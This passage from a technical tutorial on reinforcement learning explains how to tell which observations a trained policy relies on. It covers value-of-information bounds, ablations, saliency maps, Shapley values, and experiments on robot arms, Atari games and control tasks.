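so a score of 0.7 means that r = 2/3. The policy follows the sensor five times out of six. A score of 0.4 would also prove use, since every policy that ignores the sensor earns exactly 0.5. It would mean that r = −1/3, so the policy tends to do the opposite of what the sensor indicates.

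Most problems have no such exact formula, but a bound holds for a single decision. If changing X shifts at most a fraction r of the policy's action probability, then fixing X at a constant lowers expected utility by at most r times the range of possible utilities. The policy's reliance on X is therefore at least (the policy's score − V₀) divided by that range. For the sensor, this bound is 0.2, well below the true value of 2/3.

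The argument also works for groups of inputs. When two displays show the same coin, no score can prove that a policy reads a particular display, but any expected score above 0.5 proves that it reads at least one. In the XOR problem, such a score proves that the policy uses both bits.

If an observation has little value, only a nearly perfect score can prove that the policy uses it. In the problem with three sensors, the third was worth 0.026 to an agent that already had the other two. A policy that scored 0.79 out of a possible 0.826 could be ignoring the third sensor.

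### Ties between optimal policies

No equally firm argument shows that a policy ignores an observation. When X is nonrequisite, some optimal policy ignores it, but others may not.

For a single decision, an optimal policy can depend on a nonrequisite observation X only when two or more actions tie for best, or in situations that never arise in training. As the soundness proof showed, once the other observations are known, the expected utility of each action is the same whatever the value of X. If one action is strictly best, every optimal policy therefore takes it for every value of X that can occur.

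In the grade example with pass rates of 80% and 30%, each school has one strictly better forecast, so no optimal policy gives different forecasts to men and women from the same school. If exactly half of the students from school B passed, a predictor could forecast a pass for the women there and a fail for the men and still be optimal.

Near-ties matter more in practice, because trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. With pass rates of 80% and 30%, forecasting the less likely result for a student lowers the expected score for that student by at least 0.4. A predictor whose average score is within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore do this for at most 2.5% of students, so gender can change few of its forecasts. Now suppose that 51% of students from school B pass and that half of each school's students are women. A predictor that forecasts a fail for every woman from school B gives the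 less likely result for a quarter of all students, but its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The score therefore constrains the use of gender least in borderline cases, where an admissions office may be especially concerned about it.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a general version of this relationship for choices between two actions. The lost utility equals the probability of taking the worse action times the difference between the two actions' values. A low loss therefore rules out frequent mistakes only when that difference is large.

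### A linear model with two inputs

To see what training does with inputs that it doesn't need, take a model with two weights, which predicts a target y from two inputs:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose that y always equals x₁, and that x₁ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The loss is half the average squared error. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, with a small step size η. For the second weight, the update is

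w₂ ← w₂ − η × average of x₂(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y).

The model starts with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5. The final weight on x₂ depends on how that input behaves during training.

| Second input during training | Change in w₂ at each step | Final w₂ | Final w₂ with slight weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of x₁, average 0, variance 1 | −ηw₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact copy of x₁ | −η(w₁ + w₂ − 1) | 0.7 | Just under 0.5 |

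Any weight on an independent input adds random errors to the prediction, so each training step shrinks the weight by the same fraction. With a step size of 0.1, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.003 after 50 steps. The weight shrinks more slowly when the input varies less. If the input's variance were 0.01, the weight would still be about 0.18 after 1,000 steps.

An input that is always 0 during training never affects the prediction, so its weight stays at its initial value of 0.5. If the input later changes to 2, the prediction shifts by 1. A constant input other than 0 would act as a fixed offset, and training would adjust its weight until the offset was right. But engineers often subtract the training average from each input, which turns any constant into 0.

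Neither the constant input nor the independent input has a path to the target in the graph, so the test correctly marks both as nonrequisite. However, training removes the model's dependence on the independent input but not on the constant one.

When the two inputs are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, and training brings that sum to 1. Both weights change by the same amount at each step, so the initial difference of 0.4 remains and the weights end at 0.3 and 0.7. If the initial difference had been larger or smaller, the final weights would have been different but the loss would have been the same. If the second input later failed and read 0, the prediction would be 0.3 times the correct value.

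**Weight decay**, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It slowly removes the weight on the constant input. If each step shrinks the weight by 0.1%, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. When two inputs are identical, weight decay makes their weights equal. This is because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smaller for two weights of 0.5 than for weights of 1 and 0. The model therefore ends up using both copies, even though one would be enough.

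**Finite samples.** In a limited data set, an irrelevant input usually has some chance correlation with the target. Suppose y is x₁ plus noise with a variance of 1. The best fit typically gives an independent input a weight of about ±0.1 with 100 examples and about ±0.01 with 10,000. If there are more weights than examples, some combinations of the inputs never vary in the data, and training treats them like the constant input.

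When a policy's decision shares limited capacity with an auxiliary prediction, the decision can depend on an input that is useful only for the auxiliary prediction. Suppose the model must also predict x₂, the independent input, and uses the same output for both predictions. If the second loss counts one tenth as much as the first, the best weights are about 0.91 for x₁ and 0.09 for x₂. A larger network could compute the two predictions separately, so its decision would not have to depend on x₂.

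A reward for correct actions does less to shrink irrelevant weights than squared error does. Suppose both inputs are always 1 or −1 during training, and the agent answers "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.9, the answer always matches the sign of x₁, so the agent gets the full reward and the second input never changes its action. But if x₂ later reaches 2, the agent will answer "positive" even when x₁ is −1.

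Deep networks don't follow such simple formulas, but gradient descent still changes a network's response to an input only if that response affects the loss on the training data.

### Success in many environments

Training in varied environments can break some of these ties. If the second input copies the first in half of the training data and is random noise in the other half, the only weights that give zero loss are 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. Similarly, if the input that was constant instead varies independently of the target, training will drive its weight to zero.

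Variation across environments can also force an agent to use observations it could ignore in a single environment. The shortfall argument applies to each environment separately. If the first of two displays breaks and the agent knows this, the second display is worth 0.5, and an agent that scores above 0.5 must read it. If the second display breaks instead, the agent must read the first, so an agent that scores above 0.5 in both cases must be able to use both displays.

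Richens and Everitt (2024) study an extreme case of this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Their agent makes a single decision, knowing which of a large set of possible changes has occurred in its environment. A change can set a variable to a fixed value, transform its value by a fixed rule, hide one of the agent's inputs, or be a random mixture of such changes. For each change, the agent must come within δ of the best attainable expected utility.

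They prove that the agent's policy then determines an approximate causal model of every variable that affects the utility, including those the agent never observes. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the method may miss weak causal links. If δ is zero, the policy determines the causal graph and the probabilities exactly. Conversely, someone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for any of these changes.

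The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its action. For example, suppose drug B cures half of all patients, while drug A cures only some of the patients with a certain gene and nobody else. An experimenter varies the fraction of patients with the gene and tells the agent what it is. An optimal agent switches from B to A when A's overall cure rate reaches one half. If it switches when 62.5% of patients have the gene, then A must cure 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 80% of them. By repeating this for other variables and mixtures of changes, Richens and Everitt recover the whole model.

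The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. This covers prediction and classification but not most robot control.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is always optimal.
- The utility function is known.
- The numbers are not finely tuned. For example, a variable that changes only the spread of the utility and never its average leaves no trace in the agent's choices.

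The last condition excludes only a vanishingly small set of problems. This is consistent with the sensor example, where an observation was worthless over a wide range of accuracies. The probabilities in that example were fixed, whereas Richens and Everitt vary the environment until the best action changes.

Richens and Everitt's theorem strengthens the prediction that a robust agent will use the observations that are requisite in the graph. For a single decision, every requisite observation is material for some choice of probabilities and payoffs. An agent must use that observation to do well enough across a set of environments that includes such a case. But few training programmes come close to the variety of environments the theorem requires, and Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to reveal less of the causal model.

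The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce a robust agent. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a model learns to predict a label from a feature that the label causes. Ordinary training data generally fit the opposite causal direction equally well, so even unlimited data from one environment may not be enough to learn how to adapt to others. As Levine points out, the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents the causal model internally.

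### Later theorems on goals and memory

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, which brings it closer to reinforcement learning.

Other work varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can complete many different sequences of sub-goals in a fully observed environment. It gives a method for using such an agent's policy to estimate the probability of each next state after each action. If the agent is optimal for sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, the method estimates a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. Longer sequences allow more accurate estimates. The paper also proves that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not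 contain any information about these probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered models were accurate even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and cannot see the whole state.

These theorems concern what an observer could infer from an agent's behaviour across many goals or environments. They don't show that the agent relies on a particular input in a given case. Two further results are more relevant to whether it does, because they concern an agent's memory of its own history.

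Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way after both, so it will often be wrong after at least one. Suppose each correct bet wins with probability at least 0.8, and 10% of the tests involve such a pair that the agent confuses. Its success rate must then fall short of the best attainable by at least 3.75% on average. A smaller shortfall rules out that much confusion. The argument doesn't apply to differences between histories that are irrelevant to all the tests.

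Yamin and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that must work out which environment it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same state. An agent whose memory is the same in both must act the same way in both, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Its loss in that environment is therefore at least

½ × ρ × γᵀ × gap,

where ρ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the state, γ the discount factor, T the latest step at which the agent reaches it, and the gap is the smallest cost of a wrong action. If the agent's loss is smaller than this in both environments, its memory must differ between them. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1, the threshold is about 0.45 for a choice at step 10, but only 0.07 for one at step 200. A good overall score is therefore weaker evidence that the agent remembers what it needs for distant choices.

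In the fork experiment, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could predict from an agent's internal state which version of the world the agent was in. When the agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and come back, accuracy was between 97% and 100%. For agents without memory, it stayed at 50%.

The theorem measures loss against an agent that knows the version from the start, but the agents in the experiment could not have learned the version from the corridor. They therefore could not meet the theorem's condition on their first arrival, although their memories did diverge as the theorem describes.

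## Measuring which observations a policy uses

A policy's score sometimes proves that it uses an observation, but usually an engineer has to run an experiment. The engineer can train one policy with the observation and one without it and compare them, or alter the observation while a trained policy runs. Researchers call both experiments ablations, but only the second tests whether a particular trained policy uses the observation.

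### Before and after training

Suppose that training with an observation X produces a policy with expected return J, and training without it produces one with expected return J₀. Let V and V₀ again be the best attainable returns with and without X. Each trained policy falls short of its own ceiling by some amount, so

J − J₀ = (V − V₀) + (shortfall without X − shortfall with X).

The term V − V₀ is the value of information. The other term is X's effect on learning, which is positive if X makes a good policy easier to find and negative if X makes it harder. Value of information is never negative, so if a policy does worse after training with an extra input, that input's effect on learning must be negative.

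Altering an input to a trained policy measures how much the policy relies on that input, because the policy cannot adapt to the change. Take a policy that uses only the first of two displays of the same coin. If an engineer reverses that display, the policy's return falls from 1 to 0. A policy trained without the first display would use the second and still get a return of 1, so retraining shows no loss even though the original policy relies completely on the first display. A probe that recovers an observation from a network's memory shows that the information is there, but does not measure reliance or the loss after retraining.

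### Altering one input

There are several common ways to alter an input:

- **Constant.** The engineer sets the input to a fixed value, often 0.
- **Mean.** The engineer sets it to its average over the training data.
- **Resampled.** The engineer takes the value from another episode, which keeps the usual range of values but breaks their connection with the current situation.
- **Flipped.** If the input is a single bit, the engineer reverses it.

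One can then measure the change in return or the change in the policy's actions. A standard measure for actions is the *KL divergence*. If p(a) is the probability of action a before the alteration and q(a) the probability afterwards, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) ÷ q(a)],

in bits, averaged over the situations tested. It is zero only if the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose a policy that uses the sensor with accuracy 0.8 outputs 1 with probability 0.9 when the sensor reads 1 and 0.1 when it reads 0. The policy's network would also choose at random if the reading were 0.5, which never occurs in practice.

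| Replacement for the reading | Expected return | Loss of return | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Mean, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| Reading from another episode | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Opposite reading | 0.26 | 0.48 | 2.54 |

The policy and the sensor are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from how the engineer altered the input. Numbers for different inputs are therefore comparable only if each input is altered in the same way. The result for the mean also depends on how the network handles a reading that did not occur in training, so another network that behaves identically on 0 and 1 could give a different result.

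Measuring changes in return and measuring changes in actions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the earlier example where exactly half the students from school B pass, suppose the predictor forecasts a pass for 90% of the women there and 10% of the men. Flipping gender changes its forecasts by 2.54 bits on average but leaves its accuracy at 50%. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would miss the unequal treatment. Conversely, reversing the sign at the start of a long maze might change only the agent's final turn. The average divergence would then be small, but the agent would miss the treasure.

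The KL divergence is infinite if the altered policy never takes an action that the original sometimes takes. For policies that don't randomise, researchers therefore count the changed actions or measure the distance between the original and new actions. They can do this on recorded observations or during a live run. In a live run, a changed action leads to new situations, so later differences no longer reflect the altered input alone.

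### Saliency maps

An image contains thousands of inputs, and a saliency map scores each region by how much it affects the policy's output. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the output changes with each pixel. Perturbation methods alter a small region and run the policy again to see how much the output changes.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, use a perturbation formula that they take from Greydanus and colleagues:

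S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(X′ᵢⱼ) − π(X)‖².

Here X is the current frame, X′ᵢⱼ is the same frame with a small blur at the point (i, j), and π is the list of action probabilities. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. If blurring the ball changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the score at that point is ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09. Repeating this at every point produces the map.

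Replacing π with the agent's estimate of future reward gives a value saliency map, which can look quite different from the policy map. Only the policy map shows which observations the policy relies on. When Mott and colleagues examined an ordinary agent in *Ms. Pac-Man*, its policy was most sensitive to the area around the player, but its value estimate was most sensitive to the displayed score.

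Gradients are also limited because they measure only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a policy calls 1 with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))), where x is the sensor reading. The policy almost always follows the sensor, yet the gradient is only 0.0009 when x is 0 or 1, because the probability is very close to 0 or 1. A gradient map would therefore be almost blank at those readings. The gradient is 5 at x = 0.5, but that reading never occurs.

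Mott and colleagues also point out that a saliency map cannot show when an agent acts on something missing from the frame. If an agent advances because it sees no enemies, blurring the empty space leaves it empty. Their agents have an attention mechanism that passes only weighted summaries of the image to the policy. On four games, removing every weight below a tenth of the largest did not reduce performance, so the agents mostly used the regions with high weights.

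They also tested behaviour directly by pasting an extra fish into frames of *Seaquest*, at a place and time where none appeared in training. The agent moved towards the fish and fired. The fish was only an image, so the shot had no effect on it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

### Shapley values

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a total among several contributors. Imagine revealing a policy's observations one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of X is the average change in some quantity v when X joins the observations already revealed. With only one other observation Y, it is

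½ [v(X) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(X and Y) − v(Y)].

Shapley values computed on the best attainable expected utility don't distinguish substitutes from complements. If two displays show the same coin, each display gets ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. If the target is the XOR of two bits, each bit gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5, which is also 0.25. The values add up to the correct total of 0.5 in both cases.

For a trained policy, the Shapley values of observations depend on the choice of characteristic function v. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates each observation's effects on the agent's actions, its expected return and its own estimate of that return. In a simulated taxi task, the same features affect these three quantities differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that applying Shapley values to a policy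 explains its decisions but not its performance. Applying them to a value function explains neither, because an observation can change an agent's estimate of its return without changing its actions.

Even Shapley values for actions may not measure reliance, because computing them requires an assumption about what the policy would do with some observations missing. The 2023 paper follows an *on-manifold* approach, which fills in the missing observations with values that can occur together with the known ones. For the policy that reads only the first display, suppose both displays show 1. If we know only the second display, the first must also show 1, so the policy certainly calls 1. Knowing either display therefore raises the probability of that call from 0.5 to 1, and each display gets a Shapley value of 0.25, although the policy never reads the second.

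Filling in the missing display independently of the other would give the correct answer for this policy, 0.5 for the first display and 0 for the second. But it would require running the policy on displays that show different values, which never happens in the real task.

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every subset of the observations, and 20 observations have more than a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies ways to estimate the contributions to actions, returns and predictions with less computation.

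### Unfamiliar inputs

An altered input may be unlike anything in training, and the policy's response to it is then little evidence of its normal behaviour. For example, the linear model in the previous section could still respond to a change in an input that was always 0 during training. That response matters to an engineer who expects the input to change after deployment, but not to one who wants to explain the model's past predictions.

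Removing part of an image is especially difficult because something has to take its place. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* that a patch of constant colour adds unwanted information. In a space game, for example, a black patch over an enemy looks like empty sky, so the image shows a safe situation. A grey patch might look like a wall.

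*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a paper on breast scans, explains that fixed replacement values can also distort tests of saliency maps. It describes how Hooker and colleagues instead removed the pixels with the highest saliency and retrained the image classifier. Several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but it measures how useful the pixels are to a new model. If the remaining pixels contain the same information, a map could correctly show which pixels the original model used and still do badly on this test.

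Resampling an observation keeps its values familiar but can create combinations the policy never saw in training. If an engineer resamples one of the two displays, they disagree half the time, which never happens in training. The engineer could instead draw replacements only from episodes where the other display has the same reading, but then the resampled display never changes. A test restricted to combinations seen in training therefore cannot show which display a policy uses.

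### Redundant inputs

Redundant inputs can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a policy sees three displays of the same coin and follows the majority. Reversing any one display never changes its action, so each appears unused, but reversing two at once makes the policy wrong every time.

| Policy | Return with the first display reversed | Return with the first two reversed | Return after retraining without the first |
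|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the first display | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the majority | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The engineer can fix this by altering inputs in groups as well as one at a time, but the number of possible groups doubles with each new input. The causal graph can help them choose which groups to test. Variables with a common cause, such as several displays of one coin, are natural candidates.

### Tests of saliency maps

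Researchers often use saliency maps to support claims about an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 such claims about Atari agents in 11 papers. Forty of them explained the agent's behaviour in some way, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues formed three hypotheses by watching agents play. They tested these in versions of the games where they could move the objects, so the altered frames still showed possible game situations.

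In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall in a frame where the saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and became stronger when the wall moved right.

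In the game Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues kept the score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These interventions changed the agent's rewards by different amounts, often because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

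The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but did not reliably show how much. The effect is surprising because the displayed score doesn't influence what happens in the game. One suggested explanation is that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, which is possible because the game is deterministic.

Atrey and colleagues tested the impression that nearby enemies in Amidar are more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on saliency.

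These results cast more doubt on the explanations drawn from saliency maps than on the maps themselves. A saliency map measures sensitivity in one frame, and a policy could depend on a tunnel on the right without responding to one on the left. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by intervention.

### A yellow line with no effect on return

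*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested saliency in a driving simulator. The road had a white line on each side and a yellow line in the middle, and the reward encouraged the car to drive fast on the right side of its lane.

Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of mask. The action-matching mask, which Shi and colleagues developed, hides as much of the image as possible while keeping the policy's action nearly the same. Yang and colleagues' own mask keeps the reward the same instead. The action-matching mask marked all three lines as important, but the reward-matching mask usually marked only the right-hand white line.

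Yang and colleagues then erased the lines one at a time and measured the policy's return over 100 random seeds. Without the yellow line, the return was about the same. It fell slightly without the left-hand line and sharply without the right-hand one. They attribute this to the lane's constant width, which means the position of the right-hand line determines the positions of the others.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the action-matching mask picked out an irrelevant feature, but erasing the yellow line may have changed the policy's actions without affecting its return. They note that a car can avoid a collision equally well by steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15. If the line affected only actions, the mask would have correctly identified it as a feature the policy relied on, even though it contributed almost nothing to return. Comparing the policy's actions on the same images with and without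 the line would test this. The paper instead measures how closely the policy's actions on masked images match its actions on unmasked ones.

They also trained a policy on roads without a yellow line and found that the action-matching mask still marked the line. They took this as further proof that the mask was wrong, because the policy had learned to drive without the line. However, a policy can respond to a feature that was absent from its training.

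In a separate comparison on Atari games, Yang and colleagues gave policies only the parts of each image that a mask or map marked as important. In the racing game *Enduro*, the average return was 2,802 with the reward-matching mask, 2,755 with the action-matching mask, 1,741 with a perturbation map and 820 with a gradient map. This test favours the two masks because they were trained to work on partly hidden images, while the two maps only measure the effects of small or local changes.

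### Checking explanations against a known mechanism

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps as still mainly exploratory tools in reinforcement learning and uses them to track how agents' attention changes during training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a call for more research on which kind of perturbation suits which task.

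Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that the underlying problem is that nobody knows independently how a complex trained network reaches its decisions, so a saliency map can be convincing and wrong. They cite a 2017 experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods, including disabling individual parts, to a simple microprocessor. The results looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised.

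Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console so that gradient methods can run on it. Their version exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a standard emulator on 64 games, and researchers can inspect every step of the computation. Maier and colleagues demonstrate it by tracing how the joystick affects the screen. Researchers can use the console to check whether a method correctly explains a complex program, but it only reveals the mechanism of the game, not that of a network trained to play it.

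### Extra inputs that hurt learning

Wallin, Wiberg and Servin (2024), in *Multi-log grasping using reinforcement learning and virtual visual servoing*, measured the effects of retraining and how much a finished policy relied on its observations. They trained policies to pick up logs with a simulated forestry crane, using a depth image, a greyscale image and 16 numbers, such as the position and opening angle of the grapple. The best policy succeeded in 95% of 1,000 attempts.

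The policy was trained five times with each of several sets of observations. The measure was how many lessons it passed in 20 million steps, counting repeated passes of the final lesson.

| Observations | Average lessons passed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 91.2 | 39.7 |
| With the target angle added | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| With the crane's joint angles added | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Without the depth image | 10.4 | 6.0 |
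| Without the greyscale image | 47.0 | 30.9 |
| With the target angle but neither image | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Both added observations hurt learning. Wallin and colleagues think the target angle did so because a policy without it has to depend on the images and therefore learns to use them well. They also acknowledge that they tuned the training settings and lessons for the original set of observations, which puts every other set at a disadvantage.

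Wallin and colleagues then tested the finished policy by adding noise to one observation at a time, during new attempts and on recorded data. The policy was most sensitive to noise in the grapple's position relative to the target. Noise in the greyscale image changed its actions and reduced its reward more than noise in the depth image, even though removing the depth image had harmed training more. They suggest that the depth image may matter more during training and the greyscale image more afterwards.

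Noise in the grapple's rotation angle made little difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy controls rotation using the images and the rotation speed. They recognise that a policy may also be insensitive to noise in an observation because that observation is redundant. They altered only one observation at a time, so their tests could have missed inputs that can substitute for each other.

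### Observations needed only for learning

*Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (Terpin and D'Andrea, 2025) describes an observation that was essential for learning but apparently not for acting. The agent controlled the rotation of a cylinder in a tank of flowing water, to increase the drag on the cylinder in one task and reduce it in the other. It always observed the drag and the rotation, and in half of the runs it also received a detailed measurement of the flow. Each condition had ten training runs of an hour each.

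| Task | With flow measurements | Without flow measurements | Recorded actions replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | 25.5% | 1.8% | 23.2% |
| Reduce drag | 32.4% | 31.4% | 32.1% |

Terpin and D'Andrea recorded the actions of agents trained with flow measurements and replayed them as a fixed sequence, without observations. The replays did almost as well as the agents. A back-and-forth rotation at a fixed frequency increased drag by 26.6%, slightly more than the trained agents did.

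Retraining without the flow measurements thus reduced the result by 23.7 percentage points in the task of increasing drag. The fixed rotation achieved 26.6% without the measurements, so this reduction is not a reliable estimate of the value of information. The agents that lacked the measurements fell at least 24.8 points short of what they could have achieved. This shortfall is larger than the difference between the two groups, so the difference must come from the measurements' effect on learning.

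The likely cause is that drag usually falls at first, even when the agent's actions later raise it. Terpin and D'Andrea found this pattern in 96.1% of the runs that achieved a lasting increase. The early fall immediately rewards an agent learning to reduce drag but penalizes one learning to increase it. Three other learning algorithms also failed to increase drag without flow measurements, one even after ten hours.

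Three runs also tested whether the way the input was removed mattered. These runs kept the part of the network that processes the flow but set its input to zero throughout training. The agents still failed. Their results were about 2 points better on average, which is well within the uncertainty.

The replays show that a fixed sequence of actions can work well under the same conditions, but not that the trained policies ignored the flow. A policy might respond to every measurement and still produce a sequence that works when replayed without them. Terpin and D'Andrea propose tracking the policy's sensitivity to each observation during training, which would show whether the policy relies less on the flow as it improves.

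## Evidence on observations the task does not require

Training does not always remove a policy's dependence on nonrequisite observations. When researchers have changed such observations for simulated robots, game-playing agents and other systems, the policies' actions have often changed too. Some of these observations turn out to be requisite when the graph represents the data and objective used in training, but others are still nonrequisite.

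### Robot arms and unfamiliar objects

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained agents to reach for a red ball with one of two simulated robot arms, the Fetch or the Jaco. Every agent saw the scene through a camera, and half also received measurements of the arm's joints. For half of the agents, the simulator kept changing the colours and textures of everything except the ball. Engineers use this method, called *domain randomisation*, to prepare a policy for a real world that looks different from the simulation.

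Dai and colleagues then tested the agents in scenes with changes that none of them had encountered in training. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent reached the ball, averaged over separate training runs.

| Arm | Randomised training | Joint measurements | Usual scene | Red cube added | Dim light | Camera moved | Arm invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 100.0 | 77.5 | 46.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
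| Fetch | No | Yes | 100.0 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 98.3 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 99.7 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 15.3 | 2.3 |
| Jaco | No | No | 99.5 | 27.4 | 87.4 | 39.4 | 0.0 |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 99.5 | 25.8 | 58.7 | 39.9 | 0.1 |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 65.0 | 63.6 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 99.1 | 97.0 | 44.2 | 35.6 | 91.6 |

The cube's position is unrelated to the ball's, so an agent that knows where the ball is doesn't need to know where the cube is. But the agents observe pixels, and every pixel in the area where the ball can appear is requisite because it might show the ball. A policy therefore can't ignore the cube by ignoring an input. It has to learn which patterns in the image are the ball, and treating any patch of red as the ball works in training if nothing else there is red.

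The results fit this explanation. With the cube present, three of the four agents trained without randomisation succeeded only about a quarter of the time, while the agents trained with it lost at most 7 percentage points. A yellow ball, which contains red in RGB, also reduced the unrandomised Jaco agents' success to 28% and 45%, but a blue ball reduced it only to 72% and 91%. Randomisation puts some red on surfaces other than the ball, which makes colour alone a less reliable guide.

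Randomisation helped less with changes to features that had stayed constant in training. The camera never moved during training, so an agent could learn a fixed relationship between places in the image and places in the room. No agent succeeded more than 40% of the time after the camera moved. The Jaco agent trained with randomisation but without joint measurements did badly even in the simulator's plain default scene, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to the randomised scenes.

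Making the arm invisible removes a redundant observation for agents with joint measurements, which can locate the arm without seeing it. One of the four such agents still succeeded 92% of the time, but the other three almost always failed. They may have relied on seeing the arm, like a policy that reads the second of two identical displays. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar image may also have caused the failures.

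**Saliency and performance.** Dai and colleagues also made saliency maps by replacing each part of the image with the same part of an average image. The cube was highly salient to the unrandomised Jaco agent without joint measurements and barely salient to the one with them, yet both lost more than 70 percentage points. Of the two randomised Fetch agents, only the one with joint measurements found the cube salient, and it lost less than the other.

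The Fetch comparison is weaker evidence of a disagreement, because the maps come from the best training run, while the success rates are averages over all runs. When Dai and colleagues placed the cube in nine positions and tested only the best run, the two Fetch agents succeeded 49% and 50% of the time. These rates are far below the averages in the table, although Dai and colleagues conclude that the cube's position has little effect. The two Jaco agents still did about equally badly in this test, at 18% and 20%.

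The map for the randomised Fetch agent with joint measurements showed no clear attention to the arm's gripper, but making the arm invisible cut the agent's success rate from 99.7% to 2.3%. Either the map failed to show the agent's reliance on seeing its arm, or the strange image disrupted the policy in some other way.

### A light that shows the state of a door

The robot experiments change images in ways that are hard to represent in a small graph. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) provides a more direct test, in which an agent pulls a lever that operates a door and a light shows the door's state. The reward depends on the door and not on the light.

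In the numerical version, the agent observes the door's state X and the light Z, which equals X plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. At each step, the action influences the next value of X, and the reward is 0.1 − 0.1X² plus noise. Every path from the light to a reward that the agent can affect goes through the current value of X, which the agent observes. The light is therefore nonrequisite, and the graph is known with certainty because the researchers wrote the equations.

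One agent trained for 100 episodes of 200 steps with SAC, a standard algorithm. Its average reward per episode was 18.61 under the training conditions, 17.64 with the light fixed at 0, and 9.61 with the light reversed so that Z was −X plus noise. The light can affect the reward only through the agent's actions, so these drops show that the policy relied on the light. A second agent, which also learned a model of its environment, averaged 18.64, 16.96 and 1.30 under the same three conditions.

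A simplified version shows why training puts so little pressure on this reliance. Suppose the next value of X is X plus the action plus noise, and the agent tries to bring X to 0 with the action

−(wX + (1 − w)Z).

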